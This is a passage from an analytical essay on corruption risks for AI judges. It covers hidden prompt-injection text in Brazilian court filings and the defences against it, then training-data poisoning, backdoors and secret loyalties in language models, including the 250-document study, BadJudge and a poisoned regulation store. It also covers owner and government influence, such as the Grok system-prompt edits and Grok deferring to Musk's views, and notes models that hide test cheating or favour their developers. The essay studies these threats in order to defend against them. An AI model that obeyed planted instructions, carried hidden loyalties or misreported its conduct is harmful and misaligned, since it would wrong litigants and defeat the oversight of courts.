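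The 83 known Brazilian cases are very weak evidence of how often the trick succeeds, because courts identified all of them. There have been about 166 attempts if courts catch half of them, and about 8,300 if they catch one in a hundred. The attempts they caught were also crude. The line in Pará began with a misspelling of "attention", and Elliott's text left a suspicious gap on the page.

Job applications give a rough idea of how common the practice might become. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* cites a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden text meant to influence screening software. In more than 90% of those résumés, the hidden text was false information, such as invented skills, rather than instructions to the AI, so fewer than one résumé in a thousand contained a hidden instruction. The rate in court may well be lower because lawyers have more to lose than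 job applicants if caught, though the stakes in a lawsuit can be much higher.

Hidden information also matters in court. The 400-word passage in the Supreme Court's first case was mostly legal argument, and software that looks only for commands might miss a similar one. A model could give the passage weight without violating its instructions, and the other side would have no chance to answer it.

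Brazil could estimate how many attempts its courts have missed. The judiciary keeps a national store, Codex, which by 2023 held about 3.6 billion court documents as plain text. Sagin thinks an auditor could easily find hidden text there. That is probably true of orders addressed to an AI, but plain text doesn't show whether an argument was hidden on the original page. To find hidden arguments, an auditor would have to compare the stored text with an image of that page.

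CONPEDI's chapter argues that if a hidden instruction succeeds, that alone proves the court failed in its duty to supervise its AI. This seems too harsh on judges. Suppose a hidden line makes the AI leave the plasterer's best document out of its summary. A conscientious judge could check every sentence of the summary against the file and find them all correct. He would discover the omission only by reading the whole file, which the tool was supposed to spare him.

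### Defences against hidden text

The Minas Gerais unit suggests that judges add a defensive instruction to their requests, telling the AI to ignore any commands in the parties' documents, report them, and state whether it obeyed them. This probably helps, but the model might follow the hidden command instead, which is also a weakness of the system prompt. The last check also relies on a truthful answer, and models that cheat in tests often don't report it.

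The suggested instruction also tells the AI to draft a decision that fines the offending party the maximum amount. Elsewhere in the same note, CIJMG more sensibly advises judges to ask a party about hidden text before imposing this kind of fine. As the second Supreme Court case shows, the person who files a document may deny having written what is in it, and a judge who already has a finished draft may be less inclined to listen.

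A more reliable defence is to give the AI only what a human can see. Software could turn each page into an image and read the text from that, which would leave out white letters on a white background. Sagin notes that few systems do this, and that most extract the stored text instead. CIJMG proposes filters that strip out hidden text, which would have much the same effect. A party could still write an instruction in ordinary black type, but the judge and the other side could see it.

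### Wording that a model favours

Filters would not stop a party from using visible, truthful wording that works well on the court's AI. Lawyers have always written for their judge, and nobody calls it corruption to keep a brief short for a judge who prefers that. CONPEDI's chapter distinguishes prompt injection from priming, which means giving your own AI context and examples to get better answers. Both rely on the model's inability to separate instructions cleanly from other text, but injection targets someone else's AI. A brief tailored to the court's AI does too, but its wording is visible, so the rules against hidden commands don't cover it.

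Lerer warns that a litigant who understands how the court's AI responds to wording would have an advantage over one who does not, even if neither acts in bad faith. The advantage could be larger than any a lawyer has had with a human judge, because the litigant could test 50 versions of a brief on a similar system before filing one. According to Sagin, LexIA, the tool used by Mato Grosso's state court, can switch between commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. Anyone can pay to use those models. An outsider would not have the court's system prompt or its store of past rulings, so the tests would be imperfect, but they might still be good enough to give the litigant an advantage.

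Suppose a hotel chain has 400 disputes a year worth €30,000 each and normally wins half of them. It tests two ways of describing late payment on its old case files, and one of them raises its win rate from 50% to 55%. It would need about 1,600 runs of each version to have a good chance of telling a difference that small from luck. If the whole exercise cost €20,000, including a consultant, the comparison with a one-time litigant would look like this:

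| | Hotel chain | Plasterer |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes a year | 400 | 1 |
| Extra wins expected from better wording | 20 | 0.05 |
| Expected gain | €600,000 | €1,500 |
| Cost of the tests | €20,000 | €20,000 |

The hotel chain would make a large profit, and the plasterer would be foolish to try. A trade association could narrow the gap by running the tests for all plasterers, and the cost will probably fall. But the side with more cases would still learn sooner whenever the court changed its model.

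The 5-point effect in this example is invented, and the real one could be larger, smaller or absent in a particular court. In the "Judge AI" experiment, a small change in GPT-4o's instructions affected its rulings, which gives some reason for concern. But a model may be much less sensitive to the wording of a party's brief. Wording should also matter less where the judge decides before the AI starts drafting, as in Shenzhen.

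A court could measure the effect in its own system by having a second program rewrite both sides' briefs in plain language, without changing the facts or arguments, and then running the case repeatedly with each version. If the hotel won 60% of runs with the original briefs and 45% with the rewritten ones, a human should examine the case more closely. The rewriting program might drop something important, so the court should let both parties check its version.

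### Compared with a bribe

Hiding a line of text in a brief costs almost nothing, and a litigant can do it alone, so he has no accomplice who could inform on him. A bribe involves at least one other person, who may later talk to prosecutors, as many of Pahis's informants did.

Anyone who hides text in a filing does leave evidence, because the text stays in a signed document with a filing date, and the other side has a copy. Sagin recommends that lawyers paste the text of an opponent's filing into a plain editor before giving it to an AI, which takes about five seconds and makes white letters visible. An honest party can protect himself from hidden text for free if he or his lawyer knows to look, whereas in Bond's model of bribery he may have to pay the judge just to avoid an unfair defeat.

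The litigant also can't be sure that a hidden instruction will work. The model may ignore or report it, whereas a judge who takes a €5,000 bribe has agreed to do something in return.

Hidden text is a poor strategy for a company that is often in court, because the risk of discovery adds up. If hidden text had a 5% chance of being found in any one filing, a hotel chain that used it in 100 filings would have a 99% chance of being caught at least once, and the other 99 filings would then be easy to check. Tailored wording doesn't carry this risk because it looks like good drafting. Big litigants therefore have reason to prefer it, while desperate individuals are more likely to try hidden text. Elliott, who had no lawyer, and the lawyer who felt that the lower courts had ignored him both fit this pattern, but more careful litigants may not have been caught.

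## Tampering with training data and fine-tuning

Tampering with a model's training could affect every case the model handles, perhaps without leaving anything in the files, whereas hidden text in a filing affects one case and stays in the file as evidence. Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model later behaves as the planter wants. Many people can influence a court model before it reaches the court, but their access varies, as does what they could achieve with it.

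### Tilts, backdoors and secret loyalties

If the hotel industry wanted a court's AI to favour it, the simplest thing to plant would be a general bias, such as giving hotels' evidence slightly more weight than builders'. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with the AI systems that the American government uses, consider political biases the least worrying kind of planted behaviour. A bias appears all the time, so evaluators can find it by asking the model many questions on the subject. This is harder in a court, because nobody knows how often an unbiased AI judge would rule for hotels.

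An AI judge with a backdoor might treat hotels and builders alike until a filing contains a certain phrase, and then side with whoever used it. Ordinary tests would miss this unless a test file happened to contain the phrase. But to use the backdoor, a hotel company's lawyer would have to put the phrase in his filings, so an investigator who learned it could search the court's records for every case containing it.

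A secretly loyal model might not need a trigger phrase to favor one side. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, defines such a model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The definition excludes instructions that a model's owner gives openly, however one-sided. A court model secretly loyal to a hotel company might interpret contracts in that company's favor and discount testimony from its opponents' witnesses.

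Researchers have already trained secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download, and audits missed some of these loyalties. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the position paper, the loyalties were narrow and affected the model only under specific conditions. Nobody has yet demonstrated a model that works out for itself, in any situation, how best to help whoever it secretly serves. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models lacked the intelligence and independence to do this, but they expected that to change in the near future.

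### Who can reach the model at each stage

| Stage | Who could interfere | Access needed | Most plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training text | Anyone who publishes online, or the developer's data staff | None for outsiders | A faint tilt or a simple backdoor |
| The developer's further training | Engineers, managers, contractors who write or rate examples | A job or contract with the developer | A tilt, a backdoor or a narrow loyalty |
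| Fine-tuning on legal material | Vendor staff, legal experts who label examples, court staff who supply rulings | Control over some of the examples | The same, aimed at one court |
| Finished weights | Engineers, the hosting company, whoever installs updates | Permission to change files on the server | A different model in place of the approved one |

The last column is partly a judgement, because researchers have tested some of these combinations much more than others.

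### General training text

Developers collect much of their training text from public web pages, so an outsider can try to influence a model without knowing anyone at the company, but he can't control what the developer collects or keeps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only about 0.13% of attempts to add text to other people's web pages would get it into a typical training set. That rate is still worrying because a computer can make a very large number of attempts.

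Graf and colleagues trained small models on text with planted statements favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with 1.3 billion weights did so 52.5% of the time when its training text had no planted statements, and 71.5% of the time when they made up a thousandth of the text.

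Most of that tilt disappeared when the researchers gave the models further training of the kind that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. The table compares each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size:

| Weights | Tilt after general training | Tilt after further training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

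The remaining 2.6 points could easily be chance, since the researchers used only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. Court tools generally run on much larger models, where a bias planted this way would probably fade if the trend continues. Preferring one company name over another is also very different from deciding a case.

Graf and colleagues point out that a poisoner could more easily flood the available text in a language that has less text online. A court in a small country such as Estonia or North Macedonia would therefore be more exposed than a court in London if it used a model trained mainly on the local language.

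### The 250-document experiment

A backdoor can take surprisingly little planted text. Earlier researchers had assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

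Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make the models write gibberish after a particular cue and write normally otherwise. The models did not learn this behaviour from 100 documents, but models of every size learned it from 250, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

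Corrupting a verdict may take more than 250 documents. Gibberish is a harmless behaviour, and a judge would notice it at once in a draft ruling. A useful corrupt ruling has to be coherent, cite the right law and favour the right party, and nobody knows how many documents it would take to teach a model to write one. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier researchers found some complex backdoors harder to plant.

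Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in general training would survive the further training that a developer normally gives a model before selling it. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and the backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. A court model goes through at least one more round of training after the developer has finished. This should help weaken an existing backdoor, but it also gives someone another chance to plant one.

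### Fine-tuning on legal material

The people who choose the examples for fine-tuning know what the model is for. Banerjee and Aarne note that most data for the later stages of training is private, so a poisoner usually needs an insider's help. They also suspect that companies check this data less carefully because they expect attacks from the public web more than from their own staff. For the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, the insiders would include the people who selected past awards and the experts who labelled examples.

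Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples matters much more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. In this test, the planted examples made a model that normally refused harmful requests comply when the cue was present and behave normally otherwise. This is closer to a corrupt ruling than gibberish is, because the model gave a coherent answer that it should not have given.

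A general tilt may also last longer if someone plants it at this stage. *BiasTrojan*, another ICML 2026 paper, reports that a few hundred biased examples turned six models with 7 to 70 billion weights into biased evaluators, and that the bias persisted through extensive later training. Graf and colleagues' tilt mostly vanished, but they had scattered statements about companies through general text, while the *BiasTrojan* examples were designed to teach a biased way of judging. The biases included deference to authority, which would be a serious fault in a court that hears cases against ministries.

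An honest vendor can also build corruption into an AI judge by training it on accurate court records that nobody has tampered with. Suppose a vendor fine-tuned a model on the large cases in Szakonyi and Gans-Morse's Moscow study, where the suspect 11.5% of judges raised a firm's chances by about 9 points. If those judges heard a proportionate share of the cases, a model that imitated the whole court would favour firms by about 1 point in every large case. Total favouritism would be about the same, but there would no longer be a corrupt judge to catch.

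### AI graders that favour a cue

The closest experiments to a corrupt AI judge involve models that grade other AI models' answers. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to mark answers from 1 to 5, planted a cue in its training data, and then gave it answers containing the cue.

Marks rose by about 20% when the poisoner could only publish text on the web, and from 1.5 to 4.9, nearly full marks, when he controlled the training data completely. In another test, planting the cue in 1% of the training data tripled the score. Tong and colleagues also found that combining the weights of separately trained models was a promising defence. It brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero without making the grader worse at grading.

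In these experiments, the same person controlled the grader's training and the answers it graded. In a court, that would usually take an insider to plant the cue and a lawyer to use it, and either could inform on the other. A court case also has an opponent who can point out that a brief is weak, and often a human who reads the draft ruling. These differences make a backdoor harder to exploit in court than in the experiments, but not impossible.

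Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisoned a language model used for deciding legal cases. In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) used real Chinese judgments, but they tested the effect of social media opinion rather than tampered training. The models' predictions of compensation differed from the real rulings even before public opinion was introduced, and it made the differences substantially larger. If an untampered model is this inaccurate, a court would find it hard to tell deliberate bias from ordinary error.

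### The finished weights

After training, a model's weights are stored as files, and someone with enough access to the server could replace them with a different model's. Banerjee and Aarne take this threat seriously but think fingerprints can largely deal with it. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. The court can record the fingerprint when it approves the model and compare it with the running model's fingerprint every night.

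The fingerprint confirms only that the court is running the model it approved. If an engineer planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the court would approve that model and then protect it from changes. Every legitimate update also has a new fingerprint, so someone must decide whether to trust the new version. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to authorise each release.

Someone who wants to change a single legal rule may not need to touch the model's weights, because many court tools look up the law in a searchable document store. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added false amendment notices to a store of building regulations. One notice lowered the required height of a roof-edge barrier from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm. The researchers asked about three rules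 several times each, and all 18 answers presented the false version as current law.

A typical answer contained the real rule and a false claim that an amendment had replaced it. A judge who looked up the rule would find it quoted accurately, and would discover the fraud only if he also looked up the amendment. The people who maintain the store could plant a false document in it without knowing how to train a model. This tampering is also much easier to repair, since the court can delete a false document in minutes, whereas removing planted behaviour from weights may require training the model again.

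### Known cases

No tampered court model seems to have come to light, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. The Council of Europe has listed 176 court technology tools, mostly European, with 51 added in 2025, so many courts have had little time to find a problem. Brazilian courts found few hidden commands until they started looking for them.

Banerjee and Aarne report one real case of poisoning outside the courts. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text online that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get around the model's safety rules. The account Banerjee and Aarne cite is partly by Pliny, who had an obvious interest in claiming success. If it is accurate, one person with no inside access weakened the safeguards of a widely used model, but did not make it favour anyone.

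One AI model has already shown undisclosed deference to its developer's owner. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said this was unintended and arose from what the model knew about its own origins. If so, nobody planted the behavior, and it was not a secret loyalty in the paper's sense. But a court might have trouble telling the difference, and a litigant suing one of Musk's companies would have much the same objection whatever the cause.

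### Why defenders may have the advantage

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the planted text first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Banerjee argued in May 2026 that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than harmful aims an AI develops by itself during training. A person has to plant a loyalty, and it has to benefit somebody, which gives investigators more to look for. He did not claim the defence would be easy, and he was not confident that leading developers had taken the necessary precautions.

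Banerjee was thinking of the largest AI companies, which have security teams and attract a lot of outside scrutiny. Many court tools will come from much smaller firms. *Leveraging Language Models for Document Summarization in the Romanian Judicial System* reports excellent results from fine-tuning open-weight models with 8 billion weights, which a small team can do. Suppose a vendor with two engineers fine-tunes such a model on 20,000 rulings for one county court, where the hotel chain brings its 400 disputes a year.

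The hotel chain would have a strong motive to tamper with an AI judge. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main threats, because tampering with a leading model is difficult and ransomware pays better. That reasoning is less convincing for a court, because the chain would earn €600,000 a year by winning 5% more of its disputes and could offer one engineer a share of that.

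### Whether the advantages hold for a small vendor

Banerjee suggests that defenders imitate an attacker on a model of their own to learn what traces the tampering leaves. Two engineers with a product to ship will not do this, and one of them may be the attacker. But an outsider can afford to repeat the fine-tuning of a small model, though not of a leading one. If the court gave a university the same open-weight model and the same 20,000 rulings, the university's version should decide test cases much as the vendor's does. Training involves some chance, so small differences would mean little, but a large difference in hotel cases would need an explanation. The comparison would not reveal rulings planted in the shared data, because both versions would have learned from them.

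Banerjee argues that an attacker at a leading company would probably have to ask an AI research assistant for help, so the company could look for suspicious requests in its staff's chat logs. This would work badly at a small vendor, where an engineer could use a private computer and may not need much help to produce a narrow bias. The vendor also has no one independent to read the logs.

A loyalty planted at one company is unlikely to exist at its competitors, so a customer can have several companies' models check one another's work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that governments buy from more than one developer for this reason. A county court could run a sample of cases through another vendor's model at little cost. However, fine-tuning is supposed to change how a model decides, so models from honest vendors will often disagree too. Two vendors may also have started from the same open-weight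 model, and their models would then share anything planted in it.

Banerjee expects that an attacker who has been caught once will find it very hard to try again, because employers will shut him out and prosecutors may charge him. That would deter a local engineer, who could lose his career over one bribe. It would do less to stop the hotel chain, which could deny everything and approach someone at the next vendor. If the model favours hotels in general, investigators may not be able to tell which hotel company paid.

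Banerjee counts about 25 people who would most plausibly benefit from a leading model's secret loyalty, and between 500 and 2,000 if every insider with access is included. Evaluators could test for loyalty to each of them. A court can make a similar list from its own records, because buying a bias is worthwhile mainly for parties that are often in court.

Suppose 300 companies and public bodies appear regularly in court. Before accepting the model, the court could run a test case 200 times with each party's name and 200 times with an unknown name. At five cents a run, the 120,000 runs would cost €6,000. If the court investigated only gaps that would occur by chance once in 500 tests, it should expect fewer than one false alarm. The test would probably reveal a 20-point bias and miss a 5-point one. It would also miss a backdoor triggered by a phrase that was not in the test case.

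The small vendor's best protection may be that its dataset is small. Nobody can read everything that a leading model learns from, but one person spending six minutes on each ruling could read 20,000 in about a year of full-time work. Checking a random sample would be faster. If 250 of the 20,000 rulings were planted, a sample of 400 would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one. But fewer may be enough to create a backdoor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 examples put a backdoor into a safety filter. If only 32 rulings were planted, a sample of 400 would miss them all about half the time.

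Courts hold the original rulings, so they can do better than sampling. A simple program could compare every ruling in the vendor's data with the court's archive and flag any invented or altered ones. It could also compare how often hotels won in the two sets, in case someone had chosen genuine rulings selectively. Neither check would cover examples the vendor created, such as model answers by paid experts. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also warns that inspecting content is not enough on its own.

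These checks are affordable, but a court can run them only if its contract gives it access to the vendor's training data and someone at the court has the time and skill to examine it. A leading developer has its own reasons to look for tampering, since it could lose customers around the world in a scandal. If a vendor has two engineers and the county court is its only client, the court may be the only party with a reason to check.

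## Pressure on the model from its owner and from governments

An engineer who plants a bias in a court's model has to hide it from his colleagues and the court. The model's owner, or a government with power over the owner, may not have to hide anything, because much of their influence over the model is legal. Their influence may therefore be a greater danger with AI judges than bribery.

### Appointing judges and updating models

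Governments influence human courts mainly through appointments, careers, budgets and the occasional telephone call. Most of these have a rough equivalent for an AI judge:

| Influence over human judges | Nearest equivalent for an AI judge | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing judges | Choosing a model or installing an update | Every case gets the new "judge" on the same day |
| Telephoning a judge | Editing the system prompt | One edit reaches every case |
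| Promotion and discipline | Changing the developer's rules of conduct and retraining the model | It works even though the model has no career |
| Cutting the budget | Raising the price or restricting access | A foreign company or government can do it |
| Dismissal | Withdrawing the model | A model has no protected term of office |

A developer writes rules of conduct that describe how its models should behave, and uses them in training. It could write a rule that favours itself, but if it publishes the rules, people can object. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties a developer states openly. Such pressure and scrutiny can do little about a system prompt that nobody outside the company has read.

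An operator can replace an AI judge overnight, while capturing a human court takes time. Suppose a country has 100 judges who each serve 25 years. About four retire each year, so a government that gives every vacancy to a friend needs almost 13 years to get a majority, and it may lose an election first.

Courts could slow this down by fixing the version of the model for several years and letting only a council of judges approve a change. But AI improves so quickly that the model would soon be outdated, and the court couldn't fix any faults it discovered until the council met. A shorter term, perhaps a year, with emergency repairs that the court must publish, seems more realistic.

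A minister can't threaten an AI judge with a posting to a remote town. But he needs to influence only the few people who control the model, rather than 100 judges, some of whom would refuse or talk to a journalist.

### An edit at 3:15 in the morning

Two incidents in 2025 show how few people that can be. Both involved xAI's Grok, which answers questions on Elon Musk's social network, X.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by Neowin (2025), xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say who made the edit. The edit bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized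 modification'*.

xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident it promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on employees who edit them, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Outsiders have only xAI's word that the edit was unauthorised, and a company in this position would rather blame a rogue employee than a manager. But even if xAI's account is true, one person or a small group changed a widely used chatbot's political answers twice in four months. That makes Mystal's fear that owners will secretly adjust court software seem quite reasonable.

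People noticed the May edit quickly because Grok's replies were public and strange. A similar edit to an AI judge would be much harder to notice. If someone added a line telling the AI to be cautious about builders' invoices, each ruling would still look sensible, and people would find the change only by comparing hundreds of rulings from before and after the edit.

Courts could copy xAI's best remedy and publish their system prompts, with a record of every change. The drawback is that a hotel chain could then test different wordings of its briefs on the court's real instructions. Publishing is probably still worthwhile, because the chain could learn much of what works by trial and error anyway.

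### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

The second problem was that Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's views, which a published prompt would not have revealed. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine in July 2025, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer were about Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

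Willison (2025, *Grok*) checked this himself by asking Grok which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanding a one-word answer. On his first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts containing the words Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. The Decoder reports similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but none when someone asked for the best type of mango.

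Grok's instructions were to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison guessed that nobody had told it to consult Musk's views, which fits xAI's explanation. The company later said that Grok had stopped searching for them.

If Willison is right, a model can favour its owner even if nobody has edited, planted or requested anything. India's Supreme Court justices may have behaved similarly, since they could respond to the prospect of a government job without any minister offering one. An owner who benefits from such deference has done nothing a prosecutor could charge him with.

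Users could tell that Grok was consulting its owner's opinions because they could see its searches. A court's AI may have no internet access, but its training text will still contain plenty about a famous owner's opinions, and any influence from that text would not show up in a search. To detect it, the court would have to rerun cases with and without a mention of the owner's view.

### When the developer is a party to the case

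AI companies are also parties to lawsuits. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). A human judge who owned shares in OpenAI would have to step aside from such a case, and one who asked ChatGPT to summarise the authors' briefs would be relying on the defendant's product.

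Researchers have begun to test whether models favour the companies that made them, with mixed results. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models to rank AI companies on tasks such as coding and mathematics, and compared the rankings with benchmark scores. On average, the models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified, equivalent to moving up one place in one of every five rankings. OpenAI's models did this most.

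Models that write software also tend to choose their own provider's services over comparable ones. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) found that this tendency grew when the models worked as agents carrying out longer tasks by themselves.

But judging a dispute is more like reviewing someone's work than recommending a product, and the evidence on bias in reviews conflicts. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, tested in the coding tools their developers sell, did not rate their own company's code more favourably. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models did favour themselves when they evaluated job candidates, proposals for security software and medical chatbots.

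The self-preference experiment also suggests a partial remedy. When the researchers told one model that it was another, it favoured that other model. A court could therefore leave the developer's name out of the system prompt and replace the parties' names with "Company A" and "Company B". This would work in a dispute over an unpaid cleaning bill, but not in a copyright suit about ChatGPT, where the facts would identify the defendant.

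None of these studies asked a model to decide a lawsuit against its own developer. A court could test for favouritism by rerunning such a case with an invented company in the developer's place. Suppose OpenAI's model ruled for OpenAI in 60% of runs and for the invented company in 50%. The gap might come from favouritism, or from training data that makes OpenAI's defence more believable. Running the same files on other companies' models would help show which. If they also showed a 10-point gap, OpenAI's reputation would be the more likely cause. However, those companies compete with OpenAI, so their models might be biased against it.

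A court can avoid the conflict by using a different company's model, which is easy with a tool such as Mato Grosso's LexIA that can switch between Claude and Gemini. This should be enough in an ordinary contract dispute, but not in the copyright suits, because a ruling that OpenAI may not train on books without permission would also threaten Anthropic and Google. Nearly every developer of a capable model has the same interest in that question, including those that give their models away. Human judges should probably decide such cases without AI drafts.

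### Governments as customers

A government can influence models by deciding which ones it will buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order cited diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not promote.

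Judges should be neutral, but under this order the executive branch decides what counts as neutral, and it is a party to many lawsuits. A model that a government considers neutral on discrimination may not seem neutral to someone suing that government for discrimination.

The order covers agencies, not courts, but it could affect courts indirectly, because a developer may find it cheaper to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain a separate version for the government.

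Models may also lean towards their developer's country without anyone ordering it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, compared models from seven developers before and after further training as assistants. They gave both versions of each model scenarios involving 28 pairs of countries, in English, French and Chinese, and made them choose a side. For six of the seven developers, further training moved the model towards the developer's own country or region.

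This suggests that the bias comes from developers' choices rather than from the web text they collect. The scenarios were not lawsuits, and a model that leans towards China in a forced choice may still apply Brazilian contract law correctly. But a Brazilian court hearing a builder's claim against a Chinese state company has reason to check a Chinese model for bias before using it, as it would with an American model if the defendant were an American company.

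### Governments that can switch a model off

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could take a model off the market. Citing security concerns, it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models on June 12, and that the models returned on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) called the controls a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5.

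Later that month the government put pressure on OpenAI too. On June 26 the company confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Officially, the United States has no licensing system for AI models. The executive order of June 2026 describes its framework for reviewing them as voluntary, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made it compulsory without a statute. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finalised it in August but declined to publish it. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding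 which models get approval.

The government's stated concern was security, and none of these accounts suggests that it wanted to change how a model would decide a lawsuit. Still, a foreign court that had built its AI judge on Fable 5 would have lost it for 19 days because of a decision in Washington. If the government can cut off a model under unpublished rules, its developer has a strong reason to keep officials happy, perhaps by making the model a little more deferential to government agencies without being asked. A formal licence would at least come with written conditions that the developer could challenge.

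If a court runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer can't withdraw it and no foreign government can switch it off. The model would still carry any bias from the developer's training, and the court's own government would still control the servers, staff and budget.

Governments could gain power over AI judges even without pressuring developers. In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, Winter expects people to see an AI judge as less democratically legitimate than a human one. Parliaments would use this to justify increasingly narrow rules that leave the AI little to decide. Voters who disliked a ruling would blame the politicians who wrote the rules or chose the AI, so even a government that believed in independent courts would feel pressure to tighten its control.

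This is speculation about AI much more advanced than any Winter could observe, and it might not happen where people distrust parliament more than they distrust computers. But it identifies a real difference, because a politician can tell an angry voter that he has no power over a human judge, while that excuse is weaker if his government bought the AI judge and can update it.

### Software that supervises judges in China

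China has gone furthest in using software to control how courts decide. Papagianneas's review of Chinese scholarship, *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?*, found that the country's "smart courts" handle nearly the whole court process on digital platforms and that supervision is one of their main aims. Most of the software monitors human judges rather than replacing them. Some researchers see it mainly as a way to reduce local corruption, others as a way to increase control from above.

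The case for the first view begins with Chinese courts, where judges used to need their court leaders' approval for the rulings they drafted. A hotel company could therefore bribe a court vice-president who had not heard the case. Reforms that began in 2014 took away the leaders' power to approve rulings, required them to record any intervention and made judges answerable for their decisions for life. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) cites research that found far fewer opportunities for corruption afterwards, partly because leaders feared that a recorded intervention would hurt their careers.

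The leaders then became afraid to supervise at all, including in cases the Communist Party wanted them to watch. National rules list four types of case that they must monitor:

- **Group disputes** that may affect social stability.
- **Difficult cases** with a significant impact on society.
- **Possible conflicts** with earlier rulings of the same court or a higher one.
- **Complaints** that the judge has broken the rules.

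The first type, which helps to contain a strike or a protest, triggers the same procedure as the last, which helps to catch a judge who takes bribes.

At the intermediate court in Yibin, in Sichuan province, software now finds these cases. It reads each new file, checks it against a list of criteria and sends the sensitive ones to a court leader. The leader must choose a response from a menu, and the program records the choice, the reasons and the result. It also records a failure to respond and can alert the court above. The leader may read the file, ask the judge to report, or replace the judge, but he may not rewrite the ruling himself. If he disagrees with it, he must take the case to a meeting of judges. Yibin's rules also forbid him to give the judge oral instructions.

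The platform should make it harder for a vice-president to do a hotel company a favour, because it records everything he does there. But he could still speak to the judge in a corridor. Papagianneas cites research in which court leaders avoided registering even lawful interventions. Court leaders have great influence over judges' careers, so they can dissuade a judge from recording the conversation. National guidance from 2021 does not explicitly forbid oral instructions.

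Papagianneas accepts that the software can curb improper interference, but he argues that it also makes political intervention more systematic. The authorities can leave routine cases to the law and rely on the program to find the few that matter to them. In *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) warn that such analysis could diminish judges' authority. They also think the usual picture of China as a model of digital authoritarianism is too simple, because the data are incomplete and the algorithms often untested. The software could even give the state new blind spots about its own officials. Winter points to more optimistic work by Deng (2019) on how AI may have made Chinese judges more independent.

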